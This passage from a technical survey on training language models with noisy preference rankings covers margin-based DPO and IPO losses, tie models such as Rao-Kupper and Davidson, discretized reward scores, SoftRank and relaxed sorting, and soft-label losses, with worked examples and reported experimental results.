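where f is an increasing function and α controls the strength. They derive the loss from the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry model: $\sigma(s_w - s_l - m)$ is the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than m.

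The table shows the weight on four pairs when their implicit gap is zero, with α = 1.

| Pair | Score gap | No margin | Constant margin of 1 | Margin equal to the gap | Margin equal to log(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| C and D | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| A and D | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

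A margin equal to the score gap is small for nearly tied pairs, but it still gives them at least as much weight as DPO does, and only increases the relative influence of clear pairs. The logarithm of the gap is negative for gaps below 1, so using it as the margin lets the model slightly prefer the other response. Which gaps fall below 1 depends on the units of the scores. Dividing the gap by the threshold t before taking the logarithm would treat pairs at the threshold exactly as DPO does and give pairs below it less weight.

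A developer cannot drop individual pairs from the Plackett-Luce loss, but can still add a margin proportional to the gap. Subtracting $\alpha r_i$ from each $s_i$ in the formula gives the offset loss when K = 2. For the four responses with α = 1, the initial gradients change as follows.

| Response | Ordinary Plackett-Luce | With score offsets |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | −0.91 |
| B | −0.42 | −0.78 |
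| C | +0.08 | −0.62 |
| D | +1.08 | +2.31 |

The loss now encourages all three good responses and discourages only D. If noise swaps the scores of A and B, A's gradient changes by 0.12 instead of 0.33.

Confident errors are again the weakness. For the incorrect answer with a 6.2-point lead, setting the margin equal to the gap raises the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.998, and the loss pushes the model toward an implicit gap of 6.2 in the wrong direction.

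The early evidence for offsets came from settings where this risk was small. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier serving as the true reward. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all of the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the starting model used offsets. With 7,500 pairs, 66% did. The classifier both labelled the data and measured success, so its scores were exact by construction. The experiment shows that the size of a gap is useful when it is accurate, but not how much noise would cancel the benefit.

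When numerical gaps are unreliable, a developer can ask which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the margin of the weaker preference as a lower bound on the margin of the stronger one. A near-tie will usually be the weaker of the two, so this method should seldom require a large margin for it.

### A fixed target gap

All the margin losses above reward ever larger gaps, even if only slightly once the model has met the margin. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target and penalises a gap on either side of it. In the notation used here, the formula that Meng and colleagues give for IPO is proportional to

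$$\left(s_w - s_l - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The target is the same for every pair, so IPO trains a near-tie toward the same separation as a clear pair, but no further. With β = 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 in the log-ratio. Reaching it makes the preferred response about 150 times as probable relative to the other as it was at the start.

If training could redraw the order many times, the squared loss would bring the gap to the average target, (1 − 2p)/2 for flip probability p. That is 0.06 for A and B and almost 0.5 for A and D, so IPO separates responses in proportion to how consistently the scores order them. But IPO reacts strongly to clear pairs in the wrong order. If the model prefers the lower-ranked response by 2 units, IPO's gradient is five times as large as at zero gap, while DPO's weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.88.

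The cap has not made IPO a better method overall. In tests by Meng and colleagues on AlpacaEval 2, IPO scored 11.8% to DPO's 15.1% with one Mistral model, and 20.3% to DPO's 26.8% with another. Those tests did not vary the amount of noise, so IPO could still do relatively better on data with many near-ties.

### Margins in reward-model training

A developer can also add a margin one step earlier, when training the reward model itself. The loss has the same form, with the reward model's scores in place of implicit rewards:

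$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m).$$

Meta's Llama 2 team asked annotators to grade each preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and such grades can supply the margins. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 assign similar grades. Training with these margins raised accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set.

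To avoid grading, Qin and colleagues also propose using the average score gap in each training batch as the margin, and applying it only to pairs with a smaller gap. Training then pushes harder to widen the gap in these pairs. Some are pairs the reward model has yet to learn, but others are true near-ties or have the wrong label, and the rule treats them all the same.

Margins also widen the gaps between scores, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose people prefer one response 76% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of 1.15, which correctly implies 76%. With a constant margin of 1, it learns a gap of 1.85, which implies 86%. The margin doesn't make the order of the two responses any more reliable, so a developer who adds one has to estimate the noise again and reset any threshold based on it.

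## Recording ties instead of forcing an order

Dropping a close pair also loses the information that the two responses are about equally good. Recording the pair as a tie keeps that information, and training can use it to hold the two implicit rewards close together.

### Declaring a tie

With numerical scores, a developer can reuse the gap threshold from filtering and record a tie when two scores differ by less than that threshold. With normal noise of η = 0.5 and a threshold of 1.01, two equally good responses tie about 85% of the time. Responses A and D, whose true qualities are 2.0 and 0.0, tie about 8% of the time.

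Judges that compare responses directly can also report ties, but seldom do. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two language models compare 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. The smaller model, called 4B, declared a tie on 3.6% of pairs and reversed its verdict when the order was swapped on another 29.9%. For the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, the figures were 0.4% and about 10%. During training, they count every reversal as a tie, which is sensible because *Will the Judge Flip?* found that judges are right only about half the time on pairs whose verdict depends on the order.

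Lists need a further rule, because A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. For example, if A, B and C score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and gaps smaller than 0.15 count as ties, B ties with both A and C, but A and C do not tie. A loss that sums over pairs can use all three comparisons, but a developer who ranks the responses in tiers must either put all three in one tier or separate two that are tied.

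### Probability models for a tied pair

The Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie, but two extensions from around 1970 do. Here d is the gap $s_i - s_j$ between two implicit rewards.

Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge cannot perceive small differences, and names a winner only when the noisy difference exceeds a threshold α. This gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

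The tie parameter is $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, and ν = 1 restores the Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson wanted the odds between the two possible winners to stay the same as in Bradley-Terry, which they do not under Rao and Kupper's model. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(i \succ j).$$

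Here ν = 0 restores Bradley-Terry.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put both models into DPO. They set ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. The table gives the tie probabilities for the running example with those settings.

| Pair | Gap d | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
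| A and B, scores as they stand | 0.1 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| A and D, scores as they stand | 2.0 | 24.6% | 39.3% |
| A and B, rescaled for noise | 0.26 | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| A and D, rescaled for noise | 5.13 | 1.5% | 13.3% |

The first two rows greatly overstate the probability of a tie between A and D. Their formulas assume noise of about 1.28 score units, but the example has noise of 0.5, so each gap should first be divided by c = 0.39, the constant from the Gumbel version of the flip formula. Even after this rescaling, Davidson's model gives many more ties between clearly different responses, because its tie probability falls only half as fast on a logarithmic scale as the gap grows.

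The Rao-Kupper model suits ties declared when two scores differ by less than a threshold. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a threshold of t gives exactly this model with α = t/c. A threshold of 1.01 gives α = 2.59 and ν of about 13, far above the 3 that Chen and colleagues used.

### The gradient from a tie

A tied pair produces no gradient when the two implicit rewards are equal, and otherwise pulls them together. The table compares this with ordinary DPO when response i is stored as the winner. Positive values mean the update widens the gap in favour of i, and negative values mean it narrows the gap. The last column shows ordinary DPO averaged over both possible orders.

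| Current gap | DPO, i wins | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson tie | DPO, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.37 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.85 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Rao-Kupper ties pull the gap toward zero most strongly, about three times as strongly as Davidson ties when the gap is small. For pairs with a winner, the Rao-Kupper loss is the same as DPO with a constant margin of α, which is 1.10 when ν = 3.

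If two responses have equal implicit rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, so one can still be more probable than the other. If the reference model already favours long answers, a tie between a long answer and a short one preserves that bias.

### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested their two losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the combined data were ties. For summarisation, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human preferences, then treated the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each prompt as tied. These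 ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version labelled as the winner, lowered quality on all three test sets. It also kept the trained models closer to the reference model. Adding the same pairs with either tie-aware loss did not lower quality. The best results were similar to those of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but the models diverged less from the reference model. The tie-aware losses therefore offered little improvement in peak quality over dropping the ties.

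The implicit rewards changed more. The next table covers new Chinese-English translations, for models trained with β = 0.1.

| Training | Mean gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs had strong preferences between translations that BLEURT scored almost equally. Some of those preferences may reflect real differences that BLEURT misses, but a spread of 13 is hard to explain that way. Filtering keeps arbitrary orders out of the training data, but the model can still become arbitrarily confident about close pairs. With the Rao-Kupper decision rule, this model recognised only 33% of new tied pairs, compared with 72% for the model trained with the Rao-Kupper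 loss. However, the model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss recognised fewer clear pairs, 75% compared with 87%.

### Ties in a ranked list

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing one response. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, let each choice fall on a set of tied responses instead. The probability of choosing a set T of t responses is proportional to

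$$\delta_t \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in T} s_i\right),$$

where δ₁ = 1 and the other δ's control how common ties of each size are. For two responses this is Davidson's model with δ₂ = 2ν. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, apply it at every stage of a full ranking.

They also point out that a tie can be a real outcome, like a drawn football match, or it can mean that a strict order exists but the measurement was too coarse to reveal it. Davidson-Luce models the first kind. For the second, one can add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every strict order that fits the tiers, which gives the partitioned Plackett-Luce likelihood.

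Suppose the developer records A, B and C as one tier above D. The table shows the initial gradients, with every δ set to 1 for Davidson-Luce.

| Response | Strict order A, B, C, D | Partitioned | Davidson-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| B | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| C | +0.08 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| D | +1.08 | +1.08 | +0.25 |

Both tied versions encourage the three good responses equally and discourage only D. The partitioned gradients are also close to the ordinary loss's gradients averaged over many noisy orders (−0.43, −0.36, −0.29 and +1.08), but they require only one list.

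The two likelihoods have different effects as training goes on. If A's implicit reward rises far above B's and C's, Davidson-Luce pushes it back down, because the tie counts as evidence that the three are equal, whereas the partitioned likelihood never lowers A's reward for exceeding B's. If all the responses to a prompt are in one tier, the partitioned likelihood is always 1, so the list has no effect on training.

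Modeling ties takes little computation when lists are short. A Davidson-Luce choice among K responses has $2^K-1$ possible outcomes, which is 15 for four responses, 255 for eight and 65,535 for sixteen. A developer can reduce this number by limiting the size of ties. For the partitioned likelihood, the number of strict orders grows with the factorial of the size of the largest tier above the bottom one. Seven responses tied above an eighth have 5,040 possible orders, and fifteen tied above a sixteenth have 1.3 trillion.

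Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, found a way around the factorial. Using the Gumbel form of Plackett-Luce, they write the probability that every response in tier S beats every response below it as

$$\int_0^1 \prod_{i\in S}\left(1-u^{\exp(s_i-s_{\text{below}})}\right)du,$$

where $s_{\text{below}}$ is the logarithm of the sum of exp(s) over the lower responses. A computer can approximate this one-dimensional integral with work that grows as the cube of the tier's size. For lists of eight, any of these methods should take little time compared with running the language model on the eight responses.

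Ma and colleagues tested their method on simulated rankings and on choosing document labels from very large sets. Firth, Turner and their colleagues built Davidson-Luce for statistical analysis. Neither group trained a language model, and it is unclear whether anyone has since used either likelihood to align one.

### Ties in the reward itself

In group-based reinforcement learning there is no ranking likelihood to change, so tied responses have to get equal rewards. Most reward models never give equal rewards. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

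RewardBench 2 has a section called Ties for questions with several correct answers. A reward model gets 60% of the credit for a prompt if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. It gets the other 40% if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model can therefore do well while scoring equally good answers quite differently. Viswanathan and colleagues also measured how often a reward model ordered a good and a bad answer correctly. For pairs of equally good or equally bad answers, they measured how often the two scores were within 10% of the spread for that prompt.

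Their remedy is to group the scores into levels. To estimate the noise in each score, they run the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of the model's units each time. They then group responses so that any two in a group probably differ by less than a set amount Δ, and replace each score with a whole number shared by its group. Requiring every pair in a group to be close avoids long chains of near-ties.

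| Reward model | Good and bad ordered correctly | Equal pairs scored as equal | RewardBench 2 Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

Grouping raised the average of the first two measures for all four models but lowered the official score. The official test is strict, since a model loses the whole 60% if it groups even one correct answer with a wrong one. But for GRM in particular, grouping merged many answers that really differed.

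The noise estimate may matter less than Δ. With normal errors, a variance estimated from four runs has a standard error of about 80% of its value, yet using more runs did not improve the results. An auditor would want more than the 13 handwritten prompts that Viswanathan and colleagues used to choose Δ for each reward model.

The grouped rewards did fairly well in training. In one experiment, 20% of a reward model's training pairs favoured hedged language over confident language in equally correct answers. A language model trained on the reward model's raw scores learned to hedge heavily and got worse at the task, while grouping the scores limited the hedging. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and the four public reward models. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never worsened them by that much.

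That is a loose standard with only three runs per setting. With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty for leaving the reference model, average accuracy on the MATH mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed. The largest gains came where training on raw scores had lowered accuracy. With ArmoRM and the same penalty, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 45.1%, still below the model's 47.2% before training. Grouping seems to have protected against bad rewards more than it improved good ones.

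### Teaching a reward model to tie

A reward model can also learn ties from its training data. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people mark generated videos as pass or fail, for example for distorted bodies. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these marks, but on only 55% of comparisons between two videos. A pass beats a fail, and two passes form a tie, which enters the loss as half a win for each video. Two fails do not form a tie, because one can be much worse than the other. Ties between poor text responses call for the same caution, because poor responses often vary more in quality than good ones.

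Adding the ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, which was 78.3% with them and 77.6% without. But the video generator trained with it improved more, scoring 0.900 instead of 0.869 on a measure of how realistic people look, and 0.330 instead of 0.172 on motion quality. An accuracy test on pairs with a clear winner would not have shown this benefit. Lian and colleagues attribute the larger improvement to smaller advantages for the top-scoring videos in each group.

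### Tiers from a judge

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, let a judge model tie responses when ranking them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images. The judge received together all the responses with a correct final answer and sorted them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning. Each response's score was one point for every response below it plus half a point for every tie, divided by the number of other responses. The reward was this score minus the group average.

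With A, B and C in one tier above D, the rewards are +0.17 for each of the three and −0.50 for D. A strict ranking would have given one of the three good responses a negative reward. If the judge ties all the responses, every ranking reward is zero. But one mistaken split among equal responses still has a large effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

The trained model gave a correct answer with consistent reasoning 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% when the judge scored each response separately and 47.4% with no judge. Four ways of converting tiers to rewards gave results within 1.5 points of each other. All four kept the ties, so the experiment does not show how much the ties contributed.

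De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper model for the same purpose. For each moral dilemma, their 4B model wrote eight arguments and judged all 28 pairs in both orders. They fitted a strength to each argument, counting a pair as a tie if the verdict reversed when the order was swapped. They then subtracted the average reward of the other seven arguments from each argument's reward. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal arguments produced small updates.

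Training reduced how often the model changed its answer to ambiguous dilemmas when the options were reordered, from 14.3% to 6.6% of the time. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers did not train a version without ties, so we can't infer much about the tie model from either change. Since reversals and accuracy both fell, fewer reversals are weak evidence of better judgment.

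### Using ties to remove a bias

When two responses are close in quality, surface traits such as length often decide which one wins, and a tie between two responses that differ only in such a trait can counteract this. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, create these ties. They take the winning response from an existing pair and change one or more traits that should not matter, for example by removing its emojis. They then choose at random which version to label as the winner and add the pair to the training data for ordinary DPO.

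For a tie with implicit gap m, the average gradient is proportional to

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

and acts only on the trait that differs. It is zero if the model is already indifferent and grows with the model's preference. In the earlier example, length bias made the longer response win 69.5% of 10,000 near-ties, and the implicit gap settled at 0.82. Adding 10,000 such ties in random order would bring the longer response's share down to about 60% and the gap to about 0.40.

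Since a tie has no effect when the model rates both items equally, Moya and colleagues train a model on the original pairs, measure its gap on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They then train a new model from scratch. Assuming a log-linear model and normally distributed trait differences, they prove that this way of selecting ties is the best on average among rules that use only the gaps.

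The method was tested on Llama-3.2-1B with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated positively with quality in training but negatively in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones, and even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In the second task, safer answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, and the same comparison between selected and random ties gave accuracies of 68.4% and 59.3%.

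The method depends on the two responses being equal in quality, which the researchers ensured by changing only details that do not affect it. Near-ties in ordinary preference data may not be equal. If a trained model strongly prefers one of two responses that the reward model scored equally, the preference may reflect a real difference that the reward model did not detect. Choosing natural ties by the strength of this preference would then select the pairs least likely to be true ties.

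### Do ties throw away real differences?

Recording close pairs as ties discards many correct orders. With a reliability of 0.8 and noise of 0.5, a threshold of 1.01 labels 48% of pairs as ties, and about 72% of those pairs were in the correct order. A threshold of 0.5 labels only 25% as ties, and about 62% of those were in the correct order. If the threshold is wide enough to make the remaining orders very likely to be correct, a tie therefore does not mean that the two responses are equal.

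Recording a tie loses less information when the two items are very close. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of arguments. On the pairs that people rated most alike, the 4B judge agreed with the human preference only 55% of the time, and the larger one 57%, even after the researchers set aside ties and reversals. For the 4B judge, that means 55 right orders and 45 wrong ones in every 100 such pairs, a net gain of 10. On the pairs that people separated most clearly, its net gain was 87.

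Small advantages can still add up over a dataset. Suppose that a useful trait, such as citing a source, makes a response win 60% of close pairs. Training on forced orders would produce an implicit gap of about 0.41 in its favour. If the developer labels all of these pairs as ties, training pulls the gap toward zero, which is worse for this trait than dropping the pairs. Tie labels can remove a weak but real preference as effectively as they remove a length bias.

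The Rao-Kupper loss can avoid this if α matches the threshold. With a threshold of 1.01, about 10% of the pairs in this example are recorded as wins for the better response, 5% as losses and 85% as ties. A model fitted with the matching α of 2.59 recovers the gap of 0.41 from the imbalance between wins and losses. With ν = 3, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, it would learn a gap of only about 0.12. A developer who declares ties by threshold should therefore calculate α from the threshold and the noise.

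Grouped rewards have no such correction, and they matter most late in training, when the remaining differences are small. If a group contains only A, B and C and all three get the same level, the model learns nothing from it. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping could slow learning and limit the best result a model can reach. The video experiments provide indirect evidence for this. When Lian and colleagues added a loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail, its accuracy stayed at about 78%, but the average gap between good and bad videos shrank by a fifth. The generator's motion-quality score then fell from 0.330 to 0.115.

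## Replacing hard ranks with probable ranks

A tie threshold treats a pair with a score gap just below it as equal and a pair with a gap just above it as strictly ordered, even if the two gaps differ by only a hundredth of a point. Probabilities avoid this jump. If A has a 56% chance of being better than B, training can use that probability directly.

The term "soft ranking" covers two techniques. Some methods smooth the ranks the trained model gives to responses, so that a metric such as NDCG has a usable gradient. Others smooth the ranks in the training labels, so that uncertain orders have less influence. Only smoothing the labels deals directly with noisy rankings, because smoothing the model's ranks leaves errors in the labels unchanged. Both techniques use much the same mathematics, which search engine researchers first worked out for the model's ranks.

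### SoftRank

Taylor, Guiver and colleagues (2008), in *SoftRank*, gave NDCG a usable gradient by treating every score as uncertain, so that a small change in a score always shifts the probabilities of different rankings. A later patent, by Taylor, Robertson and colleagues (2011), *Optimization of Discontinuous Rank Metrics*, gives the full calculation:

1. Treat each score as the mean of a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation for every item.
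2. For each pair, compute the probability $\pi_{ij}$ that item i beats item j.
3. For each item j, build a distribution over ranks. Start with j alone in first place and add the other items one at a time. Each new item i either beats j, which moves j down one place, or leaves it where it was:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{rank } k) = \pi_{ij}\,p_{\text{old}}(\text{rank } k-1) + (1-\pi_{ij})\,p_{\text{old}}(\text{rank } k).$$

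4. Replace each item's discount in NDCG with its expected discount under this distribution.

The expected rank needs only the second step, since it is one plus the sum of the probabilities of losing to each other item:

$$E[\text{rank}_j] = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \pi_{ij}.$$

In the running example, with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, A loses to B with probability 0.444, to C with 0.389 and to D with 0.002. A's expected rank is therefore 1.83. The expected discounts in the table use the exact rank probabilities.

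| Response | Hard rank | Expected rank | Hard discount | Expected discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 3 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D | 4 | 3.99 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The hard ranks put A as far above B as C is above D. The expected ranks put A, B and C close together and D well below them.

Expected ranks are exact, but the distribution in step 3 is approximate because it treats A's comparisons with B and C as independent, although both depend on A's score. Leaving D aside, it gives A a 34% chance of ranking first, 49% second and 17% third, while the true figures are 42%, 33% and 25%. The patent includes a correction, Sinkhorn scaling, which repeatedly rescales the table of rank probabilities until every row and column adds up to 1. This changes A's figures to 45%, 33% and 23%.

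Taylor and colleagues also found that a discount that decreases linearly with rank worked best in training, even though they wanted to improve ordinary NDCG. With a linear discount, the expected metric depends only on the expected ranks, so step 3 is unnecessary.

In *Learning to rank with SoftRank and Gaussian processes*, Guiver and Snelson explain that SoftRank is a version of Thurstone's model, in which each item has a distribution over scores, and these distributions imply a distribution over rankings. The spread of scores in Thurstone's model describes real variation in an observer's impressions, whereas SoftRank adds random noise to a neural network's scores to obtain a gradient. Guiver and Snelson replaced this artificial noise with uncertainty estimated by a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a variance with each prediction.

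### Relaxed sorting

Other methods smooth the sorting operation itself. Sorting a list is the same as multiplying it by a permutation matrix, in which each row stands for a position and has a single 1 in the column of the item that belongs there. A method called NeuralSort replaces each row with weights spread over several items. For K items with scores s, the weights for position k are

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(K+1-2k)\,s - a}{\tau}\right),$$

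where $a$ lists each item's total absolute distance from the other scores and τ is a temperature. (In this formula τ is a number, not a ranking.) Swezey, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *PiRank*, and Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021), in *NeuralNDCG*, multiply the gains by this matrix to get a smooth version of NDCG.

The temperature τ controls how closely the weights follow the hard ranking. For the four example scores, the first-place weights on A, B and C are 39%, 35% and 26% at τ = 1, and 72%, 27% and 1% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the method recovers the exact metric. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the approximation more accurate, but it also makes the gradients more variable.

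The weights at τ = 1 are close to the true chances of ranking first only by coincidence. Developers choose τ to make training work, so it need not match the noise η in a reward model's scores. The same is true of the smoothing in the NDCG losses of Zhao and colleagues and of DRPO. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) reports that DRPO's developers also tried NeuralSort and PiRank for preference training.

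### Soft labels for pairs

To smooth the labels, a developer can replace "A beats B" with a probability $\hat p$ that A is better. With d as the gap in implicit reward, the simplest loss is conservative DPO (cDPO):

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -\hat p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-d).$$

This is the DPO loss averaged over both possible orders, weighted by their probabilities. Its gradient is zero when

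$$d = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

Random flips would reach the same balance, about 0.2 for A and B, if training could redraw the order many times. Training on a stored order can widen the gap on one pair indefinitely, whereas a soft label limits the gap even if the model sees that pair on every pass.

When the label comes from an observed score gap, $\hat p$ should include the factor √R from the earlier formula. A soft label still contains some of the original error. Suppose noise raises B's score to 2.5. With R = 0.8, the label gives B a 74% chance of being better than A, which is wrong, but less wrong than a hard label would be.

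*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another loss, GDPO, which multiplies the gap by the strength of the preference:

$$L_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,d\big).$$

The table compares the push on A and B, where $\hat p$ is 0.556. Positive values widen the gap in A's favour.

| Current gap | DPO, A stored as winner | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
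| −2 | +0.88 | +0.44 | +0.06 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.32 | +0.05 |

The two soft losses are identical when the gap is zero. As the gap grows, cDPO pulls the responses back together, much as a tie does, while the pair has almost no effect under GDPO. For A and D, where the label is almost certain, both losses are close to DPO.

The GDPO researchers tested all three losses on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, using probabilities from a larger model, PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat PaLM 2-L's. "Uncertain plans" is a version of the planning dataset without labels of 0.8 or higher.

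| Loss | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Plans | Uncertain plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| cDPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| GDPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

GDPO came first on all four, but it beat DPO by only about 2 to 3 points. The model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so part of the gain could come from matching that model's preferences more closely.

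The poor results for cDPO are more surprising, since it is the loss that fits the probabilities correctly. It was also the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the larger model would prefer. DPO's accuracy on that task fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6% on pairs that included a GPT-4 response.

The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good responses. In their simulated choice among 100 actions, the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. The policy learned with cDPO matched the data accurately and kept that peak, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to better actions. With such a peak, a model that always writes its most probable response would choose a bad one.

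The limit on the implicit gap probably matters too. Because no label exceeds 0.8, cDPO's target gap is never larger than log 4, or 1.39, even between a good plan and a clearly worse one. GDPO has no such limit, and it reduces the influence of near-ties while letting the remaining pairs move the model further, especially with a larger β. On plans, GDPO worked best with β = 0.3, while DPO worked best with 0.1. A developer who wants cDPO's protection against memorised errors could lower β, so that the same implicit gap corresponds to a larger change in probability.

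### Averaging over possible rankings

Soft pair labels are enough for a loss that sums over pairs, because the average of such a sum depends only on the probability of each pair's order. The Plackett-Luce loss depends on the whole ranking, so a developer has to average it over possible rankings.

The simplest way to get probable ranks is to add fresh noise to the scores, sort them, compute the loss, and repeat. Taylor and colleagues rejected this method for SoftRank because sorting interrupts the gradient. Labels don't need a gradient, since training does not change the reward model's scores. The noise should be normal with standard deviation η/√R, which reproduces the correct uncertainty about true quality under the assumptions behind the earlier formula. The audit's accuracy curve provides an estimate of this ratio.

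With R = 0.8, averaging over rankings sampled this way changes the initial gradients in the running example as follows, treating D as always last:

| Response | Stored order | Average over sampled orders |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| B | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| C | +0.08 | −0.30 |
| D | +1.08 | +1.08 |

The averaged loss encourages all three good responses and keeps a slight preference for A, which a three-way tie would remove. Averaging adds little computation because the language model processes each response once and every sampled order uses the same implicit rewards. With 100 sampled orders, the sampling error in A's gradient is only about 0.03.

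Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, avoids sampling by giving the list a single set of target probabilities $q_i$, one for each response:

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

The targets can come from a softmax over the reward scores. If the developer first divides the scores by c = 0.78η, each target is the chance that the response would rank first under Gumbel noise. For A, B, C and D these chances are 42%, 33%, 25% and 0.2%. The initial push on C is almost zero because its target nearly equals its starting share of one quarter. This loss mostly teaches which response is best, so a developer who also wants to encourage C should average over rankings instead.

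Wang tested soft labels on artificial data with four items per list, using neural networks of up to about 260,000 parameters, not language models. The tests covered four kinds of corruption at three levels each and measured the probability that the trained network gave the best item.

| Training | Average over 12 settings |
|---|---|
| Pairs, hard labels, no reference model | 60.5% |
| Pairs, soft labels, no reference model | 57.3% |
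| Pairs, hard labels, with reference model | 73.0% |
| Pairs, soft labels, with reference model | 74.5% |
| Lists, better of two versions in each setting | 77.4% |

Wang writes that hard labels won in 7 of the 12 settings, but the detailed results do not match. Soft labels won 9 settings with a reference model, and hard labels won 10 without one. The runs with a reference model are more relevant here because DPO normally uses one, although Wang calls the version without it "standard DPO". In those runs, soft labels helped by 1.5 points on average. The listwise figure is slightly inflated because it takes the better version each time.

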